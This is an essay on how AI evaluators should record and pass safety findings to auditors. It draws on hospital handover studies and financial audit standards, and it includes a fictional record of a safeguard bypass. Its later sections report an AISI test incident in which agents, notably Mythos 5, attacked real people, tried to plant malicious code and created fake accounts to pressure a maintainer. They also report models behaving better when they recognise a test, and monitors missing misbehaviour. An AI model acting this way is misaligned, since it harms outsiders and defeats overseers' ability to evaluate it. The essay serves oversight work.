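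A record of the missing valve therefore existed, but the night shift did not have it. Neither permit mentioned the other, and staff had probably filed one in the control room and the other in the safety office. According to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, Lord Cullen concluded that failings in the shift handover and the permit system had left the operators unaware of the missing valve. The inquiry had to rely heavily on witnesses because most of the physical evidence had sunk, the Loss Prevention Bulletin notes, so some details of the sequence are only probable.

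A sentence at the handover or a cross-reference on the pump's permit could have prevented the restart. AI developers could easily make the same filing mistake. Suppose an evaluator reports that a safeguard fails, and the developer's security team files the report under the safeguard's name, while the policy team keeps a separate file on the model's release. An auditor who asks the policy team for everything about the release could receive that team's whole file and still not learn of the failure.

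### What conversation does better

Randell, Wilson and Woodward watched 48 shift handoffs on three English hospital wards. In *The importance of the verbal shift handover report* (2011), they argued that technology should support the spoken report without replacing it. Speakers judged what a listener needed, skipping routine details, explaining unusual ones, and saying which patient to see first. They also gave overall impressions, such as that a patient was looking poorly, which normal readings might not have conveyed.

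Talking also exposed errors. In one handoff, the departing nurse said a patient needed a repeat heart scan, and the arriving nurse disagreed. They settled it by checking the medical record, where a doctor had noted that the scan was unnecessary. On another ward, a doctor describing the night's events realised halfway through that she and a nurse must have been talking about different patients. She would have had less reason to go back over the episode if she had written a report instead.

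Randell and colleagues cite a study of another hospital where managers set out to replace the spoken report with electronic notes. The nurses read the notes and then began updating one another aloud.

An AI evaluator could use a call to give an auditor details that a written report leaves out. The evaluator may write that testers broke a safeguard in 14 of 200 attempts. On the phone, the lead tester can add that all 14 came on the last day, after the team had found a better method, and that they would have expected many more with another week. The auditor can ask whether anyone tried the method on a second safeguard. People also convey urgency better by voice, since a careful writer may describe a minor weakness and a dangerous one in the same flat tone.

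These benefits depend on the listener asking questions, and many listeners don't. In the 503 taped sign-outs, the receiver asked no questions about 59% of the patients. Night doctors covering for another team asked about half as many questions per patient as doctors taking over their own team's patients, and some described themselves as "just covering". An auditor who regards a government finding as somebody else's business may be just as passive. The auditor should therefore take on the duty to follow up the finding, and read the evidence, before the call.

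### Would people be less honest in writing?

A serious objection to putting all of this on paper is that a private conversation might give the auditor a more honest account than any report. A developer's opponents in a lawsuit can demand its documents, and an evaluator who expects a sentence to be read out in court may soften it or leave it out.

The hospital studies did not test this directly. The nearest evidence is an experiment, also described by Randell and colleagues, in which a hospital projected junior doctors' handwritten notes onto the wall during the handoff. The junior doctors were uncomfortable because senior colleagues could scrutinise their work. But staff seemed to ask more questions, including about items in the notes that the speaker had not mentioned. The doctors might have written less if the practice had continued.

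The objection that written records could be used in court is weak for test results, because the evaluator has normally already recorded them and reported them to the developer. Telling the auditor only by phone keeps nothing out of court and leaves the auditor as the only party without a copy. People can also be sued when nothing was written down. Poor handoffs featured in a fifth of malpractice claims against American doctors training in internal medicine, according to the study of taped sign-outs. Witnesses can also be asked about a phone call, and without a record they may remember it differently.

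The objection to written records is stronger when it comes to doubts. A tester who suspects that a developer tuned a model to pass the test, but can't prove it, may say so in a call but refuse to sign a written statement. Requiring a transcript of every call would probably stop testers from making such remarks. A reasonable compromise is to leave the speculation unrecorded but write down any check that results from it. For example, the record might list the auditor's plan to repeat the test with new questions, with no accusation against anyone. If a doubt would change what the auditor does but no resulting check is written down, the doubt will be lost when the people on the call change jobs.

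### From one shift to the next year

The differences between hospital and AI handoffs affect some of this evidence more than the rest. The doctors in these studies mostly worked for the same hospital and took over within minutes. If they forgot something, they could examine the patient or call a colleague. An auditor may start work nine months after the test, when the evaluator's staff have left and the developer has replaced the model.

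The finding that people forget what they only hear should carry over well, since it depends on human memory, and nine months is much longer than a night shift. The effect sizes probably differ, so a 23% fall in medical errors is no basis for estimating how many AI findings a read-back would save. Evaluators who spend weeks on a test are also under less time pressure than doctors with 35 seconds per patient, so their written findings ought to be more complete than the hospital notes were.

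The hospital evidence is weakest on deliberate omission. Tired doctors forget things, but they rarely gain from hiding a patient's condition from the next shift. A developer relaying findings about its own model may gain from leaving some out, and a read-back won't recover what the developer chose not to mention. When findings come through the developer, the auditor should therefore ask for the evaluator's original document and, where the contracts permit, talk to the evaluator directly.

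### Combining the call, the read-back and the record

For an ordinary finding, the evidence supports this order:

1. The evaluator sends the written finding first, and the auditor reads it before they talk. If the danger is immediate, the evaluator phones at once and sends the written version the same day.
2. On the call, they go through the findings one by one from a shared list. For each, the evaluator adds what worried the testers and what could go wrong next.
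3. The auditor restates the finding in their own words: what failed, under what conditions, what is still unresolved, and who will do what by when. The evaluator corrects any mistakes.
4. The auditor writes down the corrections, the answers and the agreed checks, and the evaluator confirms them in writing. This note stays with the original finding and refers to any related ones.

Busy people are most likely to skip the third step. In the taped sign-outs, receivers repeated information back only 46 times across 503 patients. The Toronto researchers later included the step in I-CATCH, their method for morning handoffs, which ends with an instruction to confirm the handoff (Zipursky, Dhhar and colleagues, 2018, *I-CATCH*). An evaluator can make the step harder to skip by treating the handoff as unfinished, and the finding as still its own responsibility, until the auditor has restated the finding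 correctly.

Anyone who receives the finding later should get the original and the note of the call, not a colleague's summary of them. If someone's memory of the call conflicts with the note, they can check the underlying evidence.

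## Writing a finding that a later auditor can use

Anything the testers leave out of a written finding will probably be lost by the time an auditor reads it. Financial auditors had this problem long before AI evaluators did and have a test for whether a record is good enough.

### The standard from financial audit

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its documentation standard is *AS 1215*, and an amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026. An audit file must contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. This reader must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The file can't depend on anyone's memory, but it doesn't have to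 explain accounting, because "experienced" means that the reader understands auditing and has studied the company's industry.

Other rules in the standard would also suit AI findings. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their final conclusion, and record disagreements within the team. They may clarify written evidence orally, but if the file doesn't show that they did a piece of work, saying so later is not enough. When they check a sample of documents, they must identify it precisely enough for someone else to find the same items. One example in the standard is every 40th sales invoice, starting at number 452. For an AI test, the equivalent would be the list of prompts or the rule that generated them.

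According to the background to *AS 1215*, the PCAOB adapted the experienced-auditor test in its proposal from a US government standard for public audits. In company audits, information mostly passes between private parties, as when a new auditor reads its predecessor's file, and sometimes from a private firm to the PCAOB's inspectors. An AI finding would pass from a public body to a private one. Company accounts also cover a period that has ended, whereas a developer may change a model the week after a test.

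### One finding, written twice

Take the fictional evaluator whose testers broke a safeguard in 14 of 200 attempts. Suppose the safeguard was meant to stop a model called Larch 3 from answering prohibited questions about biological weapons, and the developer then changed a filter. A hurried evaluator might write:

> Bio safeguard can be bypassed (7%). Developer informed, fix deployed, now 1%.

All of this is true, but an auditor could do little with it. The table compares it with a record that would pass the PCAOB's test.

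| Field | Usable record | One-line version |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | GE-2026-031, opened 16 March 2026; retest added 27 April | Nothing |
| Model version and settings | Larch 3, build of 27 February; filter version 5; default instructions; no web search | Nothing |
| Requirement tested | Developer's safety framework 2.1, section 4: the model answers fewer than 5% of prohibited biology requests, including requests spread over several messages | "Bio safeguard" |
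| Method and effort | Two biologists, ten working days. Method A for 160 requests (days 1–9), method B for 40 (day 10). Two people marked every answer separately | Nothing |
| Raw result and uncertainty | 14 of 200 answered: 7%, 95% interval 4–11%. Method A: 0 of 160. Method B: 14 of 40 (35%, interval 22–50%) | "7%" |
| Severity and who set it | High (lead tester, 16 March). Developer disagrees: medium, because some answers contained errors | Nothing |
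| Validity conditions | Holds for this build, filter and instructions. Retest if any of them changes, or if testers learn of a stronger method | Nothing |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; uploaded images; the version with web search | Nothing |
| Required remedy | Bring method B below 5% by 17 April. Owner: developer's head of safeguards | "Fix deployed" |
| Test for closure | 200 new requests, all using method B; upper end of the 95% interval below 5%. Result with filter version 6: 2 of 200 (1%, interval 0.3–3.6%) | "Now 1%" |
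| Links to evidence | Transcripts, marking sheets and test logs for both rounds, with file locations | Nothing |

The intervals show how far the true rate could plausibly lie from the measured one. For *x* answered requests out of *n*, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson method puts the two ends at:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly for rare events. For 2 of 200, it gives a lower bound of −0.4%, which is impossible. Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent. If the testers reused nearly the same wording many times, the 200 attempts contain less information than 200 independent ones would, and the real uncertainty is wider than either formula gives.

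The developer promised a rate below 5%. The overall interval of 4–11% includes such rates, so the headline figure doesn't establish that the developer broke its promise, but the result for method B does. The headline figures also understate the effect of the repair. Every request in the retest used method B, so the retest rate of 1% should be compared with method B's original rate of 35%.

### Which model, and which promise

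Without an identifier, people have to match findings by their descriptions. If the evaluator calls the problem a "multi-message bypass" and the developer files it as a "filter gap", an auditor may count one problem as two. The developer may also submit evidence that it fixed a different problem with a similar name.

An auditor can't work out whether today's product has the same weakness without knowing the version tested and its settings, including the instructions the testers gave the model and the tools they let it use. The product name isn't enough, because developers update models without renaming them, and the filter in front of a model may change on a separate schedule.

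A record can't show a breach unless it names the requirement. Evaluators often test what a model can do without a particular requirement in mind, and in that case they should write "none" for the requirement. The auditor can then compare the result with the developer's commitments. If an evaluator guesses at a requirement afterwards, it may pick one the developer never accepted, which gives the developer an easy reason to dismiss the finding.

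### How hard the testers tried

A low failure rate can mean that the safeguard is strong or that the testers didn't try very hard. If the fictional testers had stopped after nine days, they would have recorded 0 failures out of 160, with an interval reaching only 2.3%, and the developer would have appeared to keep its promise comfortably. A record should therefore give the time spent, the testers' skills, the methods they tried and when they stopped.

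For AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, effort also includes computing power. Evaluators usually cap how much an agent may use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that raising these caps changes the capability a test measures and the difficulty of the tasks an agent can solve. If an auditor repeats a test with a higher cap and gets a worse result, the safeguard may have weakened or the agent may have had longer to work. The auditor can't tell which without knowing the original cap.

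Testers also have to record how they decided what counted as a failure. AISI found cheating in all of its own cyber capability evaluations, so a count of solved tasks may include some that a model solved in ways the testers didn't intend. Many evaluators also use an AI model to mark answers, and that model makes mistakes. An auditor who has the transcripts and the marking rules can mark a sample again.

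### Who decides how serious it is

In July 2025 the American testing centre, then called CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI described the results that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. The centre found two new security flaws, which at first looked unexploitable because of the product's other defences. Its testers then found a way past those defences that worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

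If anyone had closed the record at the first assessment, it would have described two harmless flaws. That assessment assumed that the other defences would hold. A severity rating should state such an assumption, since a later auditor can check whether it is still true even without the skill to find a new attack. The record should also show who set the rating, when and why, and keep the old rating when someone changes it. An auditor who finds "low" in the developer's copy and "high" in the evaluator's can then tell whether the two organisations disagreed or the developer had an early version.

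The developer knows which other defences back up a broken one, but it gains from a low severity rating. The evaluator has less to gain, but may not know how the whole product fits together. It is best to record both ratings with their reasons, as in the Larch 3 record, and to base deadlines on the evaluator's rating until someone resolves the disagreement. This resembles the PCAOB's rule on disagreements within an audit team, except that the developer is being examined and is not a member of the team.

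### When a finding expires

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and people start to use it differently. They recommend that every audit finding include explicit assumptions and validity conditions, which are the facts that must stay the same for the finding to hold. The finding should lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

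Automatic lapse is a good rule for favourable findings. If the developer replaces filter version 6, the 2-of-200 result no longer supports any claim about the product, and the developer needs a new test to support one. An unfavourable finding that expires should stay open and trigger a retest. Suppose the developer had released a new build of Larch 3 a week after the first test without addressing the weakness. The 14-of-200 result would no longer describe the current product, but nobody would have reason to think the new build was safer. If the finding simply lapsed, a developer could clear its record by releasing updates.

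Conditions on a finding work best when someone can check them against a list of releases. "Filter version 5, no web search" is easier to check than "valid while the system remains substantially unchanged", because people can disagree about what counts as substantial. Some conditions are outside the developer's control. A safeguard that withstands every attack method known in April may fail against a new one in June, even if the developer has changed nothing.

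A list of what the testers did not test, written with the finding, also helps a later auditor. Without it, an auditor who reads about one failure may assume that everything else passed. If Larch 3's developer later adds image uploads, the entry "uploaded images: not tested" gives the auditor a reason to ask for a new test. Evaluators will usually dislike writing this list because it makes their work look incomplete, but nobody else can write it accurately a year later.

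### What counts as fixed

If the evaluator doesn't specify a remedy, the developer may choose the easiest one. It could block only the exact wording of the 14 successful requests and truthfully report a fix. The evaluator should leave the engineering to the developer, who understands it better, but it can state the result the repair must achieve, who is responsible and the deadline.

The closure test has to be in the record before the retest. Otherwise, the two sides will argue about what the result means when each already knows which answer it wants. In the Larch 3 record, the 2-of-200 result passes the test because the upper end of its interval, 3.6%, is below 5%. If the developer had promised to stay below 3%, the same result would have failed the test, even though the measured rate was only 1%. Three failures in 300 attempts, also 1%, would have met the 3% limit, with an upper end of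 2.9%. The evaluator can calculate in advance how many attempts are needed. Even after a pass, the finding stays open until someone with the authority to close it accepts the result.

The evidence links let an auditor check everything else in the record, including the evaluator's counting, marking and judgement of severity, rather than take it on trust. If the transcripts contain dangerous material, the evaluator can state in the shared copy what was removed and point to a restricted copy.

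### The July 2026 incident in two accounts

A case from the UK shows how many of these fields a careful reader needs. In July 2026, AISI was testing how well AI agents attack computer networks. Across 122 runs, it asked seven models to solve challenges such as retrieving protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed in August that in 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the challenge and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

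Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, whereas AISI counted 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs. The figures agree, because AISI's total covers every model and Anthropic's covers only Mythos 5, which accounted for 17 of the actions. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But an auditor who received only "10 of 122" and "9 of 43" might suspect that somebody had left out a case.

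A fair reading of the finding depends on the test settings. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, a combination the public cannot buy. It hadn't specifically told the agents to avoid exploiting the internet or manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI doesn't think this mistake fully explains the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. An auditor would want to know which runs had the mistake.

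AISI numbered the incident INC-2026-07-28-01, and its follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), uses the same number. This helps readers distinguish the incident from an earlier episode in Anthropic's own testing. Without that distinction, two statements about Anthropic's monitoring seem to contradict each other. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the AISI incident immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* reports that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in the earlier episode.

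Readers can also misjudge how independent the accounts are. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes a joint review by AISI and Anthropic, while AISI (2026) states that Anthropic did its analysis independently. The two organisations shared and discussed their findings, and a few researchers on each side could analyse the unredacted transcripts. An auditor should therefore treat the accounts as separate analyses of shared evidence. AISI is also giving METR access to the transcripts for a third review.

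The incident contains at least two findings with different owners. AISI's test environment let agents reach real people, and Mythos 5 attacked them when it could. AISI promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reported on 1 October that AISI had made all of these changes and could resume most testing. These changes address the environment, but only Anthropic can change how its models behave. A single register entry for the whole incident, marked "remedy complete", would therefore hide the finding about the model. To close the finding about the environment, an auditor would also want proof that the changes work, such as a trial in which the new monitoring stops a planted attack.

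### Four rates for one model

Later experiments on Mythos 5 produced several different rates of misbehaviour, all of them legitimate.

| Rate for Mythos 5 | What it counts | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 43 (21%) | Runs with any unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | Original test on the live internet | Anthropic |
| 60% | Runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target | 100 simulated scenarios | Järviniemi and colleagues |
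| 83% | Replays in which the model began the attack on the software project | Restarted from a chosen point in the original run | Anthropic, as reported by Kumari |
| 3 of 25 (12%) | Replays in which the model kept attacking | Restarted with added evidence that the target was real, and an explicit instruction not to attack | Järviniemi and colleagues |

A developer could quote 12% to look good, and a critic could quote 83%. The problem is worse for the next model, Mythos 5.1, which tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of the runs in AISI's simulated scenarios. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that an Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulation runs. The two tests used different scenarios and counted different things, so the hundredfold gap doesn't mean that either is wrong. An auditor with only one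 of the numbers, and not its method, could conclude that the developer had almost fixed the model's harmful behavior or had barely started.

Identical results can have different meanings. In AISI's scenarios, neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code. When Opus 5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5's mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's rate might therefore rise from zero if an attack became easier, so a validity condition should mention those obstacles. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had a rate of 8%, but it often reached its text limit before it finished, so its rate could have been higher in longer tests.

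Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of these runs. Anthropic's newer models considered this much more often and attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. A record that reported the falling attack rates without this doubt would make a future auditor more confident in the newer models' alignment than the evaluators were. The record should state the doubt next to the result, because people who copy results into summaries tend to leave out the limitations section.

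### What existing formats leave out

Evaluators can build on existing forms, though each serves a narrower purpose. Inspect, the testing software that AISI released publicly in 2024, logs each evaluation's task, model name and settings, test code version, scores and full exchange with the model. The log is excellent evidence of what happened, but it has no standard place for a required remedy or a closure test. An auditor also may not be able to tell from the model's name whether the developer was running a filter on its own servers.

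STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers how developers' published reports describe tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A report that follows STREAM explains why a test is relevant to a real threat, how the evaluators built and scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's capabilities, how people perform on the same test, and how to interpret the result. Audit cards, which Staufer and colleagues proposed the same year, describe an evaluation's context, including who the evaluators were, what access they had, and who reviewed their work. Both would help an auditor decide how far to trust a test, but neither tracks an individual failure until it is fixed.

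The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) comes closest to doing that. NIST developed it so that organisations could exchange computer-security assessments as structured data instead of documents. An OSCAL file can give each finding a unique identifier, link it to a requirement and evidence, and list the planned repair with a deadline and status. It wasn't designed for AI tests, so it has no dedicated fields for prompts, testers' effort or model settings. Users can add their own fields, but two evaluators may name the same field differently, and then an auditor's software can't match them.

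| Format | Strongest on | Has no dedicated place for |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | Settings, raw results, transcripts | Severity, remedy, closure |
| STREAM | Method, effort, interpretation | Owner, deadline, closure |
| Audit card | Evaluators' identity, access, review | Individual findings and their repair |
| OSCAL | Identifier, requirement, remedy, status | Prompts, testers' effort, model settings |

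OSCAL lets an assessor give an observation an expiry date, but a date is a poor substitute for validity conditions because a developer can change a filter the day after a test or leave it alone for two years. If evaluators listed the conditions as structured data, software could compare them with the developer's releases and mark a finding "retest needed" as soon as a condition changed. Findings would then lapse automatically, as Brundage and colleagues want, provided that developers disclosed their changes.

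For now, it is probably most practical to write an OSCAL-style entry for each finding, link it to the Inspect log, and use STREAM and the audit card as checklists for describing the test. Evaluators who have to complete 11 fields for every trivial fault may start filling them in carelessly. The PCAOB lets auditors vary the amount of detail with the risk and judgement involved, and AI evaluators could do the same. A minor finding might need only a few words in each field. But every field should have an entry, even if it is "not tested" or "not known", because an auditor can't tell whether a blank means that nobody checked or that somebody forgot to record the answer.

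## Handing over findings that are secret or commercially sensitive

An evaluator may complete a record and still be unable to send it to an auditor. The government may have classified the finding, the developer may have supplied some of the information in confidence, or details in the record may help an attacker. All three obstacles can apply to a single finding, but different people have the power to remove them.

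### Why an evaluator may have to hold a finding back

Classification hinders an audit more than any other restriction. Officials can share classified information only with people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. The developer's cleared staff can't pass the finding on either, so the auditor may never learn that it exists. Only the government can lift the restriction.

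Commercial confidentiality is easier to overcome. An evaluator may have promised not to reveal how a developer's filter works or what an unreleased model can do, but the developer can release the evaluator from that promise or show the auditor its own copy. The auditor still has to know what to ask for and get the developer to agree, which can be hard because developers can be most protective of the information an auditor most needs. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, cites a person familiar with past reviews who described disputes and redactions over such material.

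Dangerous details usually make up only a small part of a record. If the evaluator withheld the prompts and answers from the Larch 3 test, the auditor could still compare the result with the developer's promise, but couldn't repeat the test or check the marking.

The evaluator should mark each field it withholds with the reason and the name of whoever can release it. If it labels the whole record "confidential", the auditor won't know whether to ask the developer for consent or the government for a clearance.

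### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The process also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models have reached it.

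Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". They also help choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

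Officials are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". They could perhaps treat an auditor as a researcher, but they don't have to, and the order creates no right that an auditor could enforce. The government's access to models is also subject to nondisclosure requirements, so an auditor might need a clearance and the developer's consent.

Officials have a good reason for some of this secrecy. Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that an adversary who knew the tests could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Hickok adds that developers will presumably learn their own scores, but that their staff without clearance may not. This could mislead an auditor who relies on the developer, because an employee might truthfully say they know of no government findings when a cleared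 colleague knows of one.

The administration finished the framework for these reviews by early August and has kept it secret. Neither officials nor companies have to release the results or even say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had submitted its Astra model, so its auditor knows to ask about that review. An auditor would not know to ask if the company had kept its participation private.

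The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The paper accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable.

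The centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, since the NSA belongs to the department that would appoint them. They would check the government's tests rather than the developers' compliance, so the proposal doesn't by itself get a finding to an auditor. It could be extended so that a cleared assessor reads the classified finding and the auditor's draft report, then warns the auditor which conclusions not to rely on.

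### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The clearest public example of commercial secrecy in an AI assessment involves METR, a private evaluator. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

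Anthropic let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, and interview about 15 key staff. In exchange, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The cuts included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, so readers learned that METR had seen no significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months but not how it reached that conclusion.

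Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it redacted confidential data that could speed up other AI developers. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help competitors go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

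Both reasons are plausible, but the first also serves Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much text was removed for each. If Anthropic had labelled every cut "commercial", "safety" or both, readers could at least have seen how often it relied on each reason.

METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also added a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the report, which uncutnews.ch reposted in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together, so a second auditor with the same evidence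 might have reached a different estimate.

Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. After METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato listed the cuts in reply to a reader's question online. They included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and Sato said none had affected the conclusions. A reader who sees only blacked-out text can't tell these cases from the Anthropic report. Government evaluators should put the same kind of statement on every finding they shorten, since it takes one sentence and reveals no secrets.

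METR's work also shows the value of letting an outsider see the private version of a document. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration in research.

### How redaction works in Illinois

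According to DLA Piper, the developer may remove whatever is necessary from an Illinois audit report before it goes to the state to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Together, these grounds cover almost any government finding that an auditor might cite.

If an auditor concludes that a developer broke its safety framework, citing a confidential finding from a government evaluator, the developer could remove the finding and the Attorney General would receive the accusation without that evidence. The next year's auditor can demand the full report, but state officials have no explicit right to it, so a private firm may know more about the breach than the officials who enforce the law.

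The Act requires the developer to describe the character of each redaction in the published copy and justify it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. The developer must also keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, so the redacted text should still exist if a court orders the developer to produce it. An auditor can also help by stating each breach in a sentence that contains no secrets and putting the sensitive evidence in an annex. The developer would then struggle to find a lawful reason to remove the sentence.

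### Full text, inspection, summary or notice

An evaluator that holds a restricted finding can share it with an auditor at one of four levels of detail. The table shows what the auditor can do at each level.

| The auditor can… | Full text to cleared staff | Inspection on site | Shareable summary | Bare notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know that the finding exists, and its severity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
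| Judge whether the developer broke a commitment | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Check the evaluator's evidence | Yes | During the visit | No | No |
| Repeat the test | Yes | Only if the host allows it | Rarely | No |
| Keep the evidence on file | Yes, in secure storage | No | No | No |

Evaluators can give the full text of a finding to the auditor's cleared staff. "Cleared" means holding a government clearance if the finding is classified, but may only mean having signed a confidentiality agreement if it is commercially sensitive. The government decides who qualifies to see classified findings, so it could keep out a firm it finds troublesome. The cleared employee may also be unable to explain a conclusion to the uncleared partner who signs the audit report.

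Each extra copy of a finding also gives attackers another chance to steal it. METR's *Updates* discloses two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an auditor that holds records of several developers' unrepaired weaknesses would be an attractive target.

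With **on-site inspection**, the auditor reads the finding at the evaluator's or developer's office and leaves without a copy. Anthropic went further with METR in October 2026, giving six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. SecureBio, on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, needs the company's approval to publish, so it could read something important and be unable to report it.

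According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. Those inspectors work for a public authority and carry information from a private company to the state. METR, however, is a private body working at Anthropic's invitation, and an auditor reading a government finding would receive information from the state.

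The main drawback of inspection is for later auditors, because a file can't meet the PCAOB's test if the evidence stays on site. The auditor should at least record the finding's number, date and version, so that a successor can ask to see the same document.

In a layered record, the evaluator keeps the full version and sends out a summary that has the same identifier and marks every omission. For Larch 3, the summary could include the model version, the promise, the result and the required remedy, but leave out the prompts and transcripts. In early 2026, METR similarly wrote a private report for each of four developers and a single public one. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the developers approved which of their non-public evidence could be made public but had no editorial control.

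An auditor who receives only the summary can't tell whether it fairly represents the full findings, so someone independent should compare the two, as METR did with the redacted and unredacted drafts behind its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Summaries can work for classified material too. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the US government has for decades published export-control thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. These thresholds tell companies in advance which rules apply to them, whereas an auditor needs to know how one model performed. Still, the example shows that officials can disclose a standard without revealing how they check it.

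**A bare notice.** This tells the auditor that a finding exists, how serious it is and whom to ask about it. A complete notice could read:

> Finding GE-2026-044 concerns your client. Severity: high. Contact: findings desk.

The contact should be an office rather than a person, because staff leave. The notice preserves none of the evidence. It also doesn't identify the safeguard, so the auditor can't tell which part of its report the finding affects. The evaluator should add the general subject, such as "cyber", whenever it can.

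### Should every auditor at least get a notice?

A notice is worth sending because it lets the auditor ask the developer for its copy of the finding, ask the government to clear a member of the audit staff, or limit its own opinion. The auditor might write that it knows of a serious government finding it could not examine, and that it gives no assurance about the safeguards concerned. Without the notice, it might declare those safeguards sound. Now that the American centre has stopped publishing its safety reports, the notice may be the auditor's only warning.

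Such a system might not need a new law, since the executive order already lets officials share assessments where appropriate. The White House task force that agreed the deadlines for hiring auditors is well placed to ask for such a system because, as Stan notes, its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

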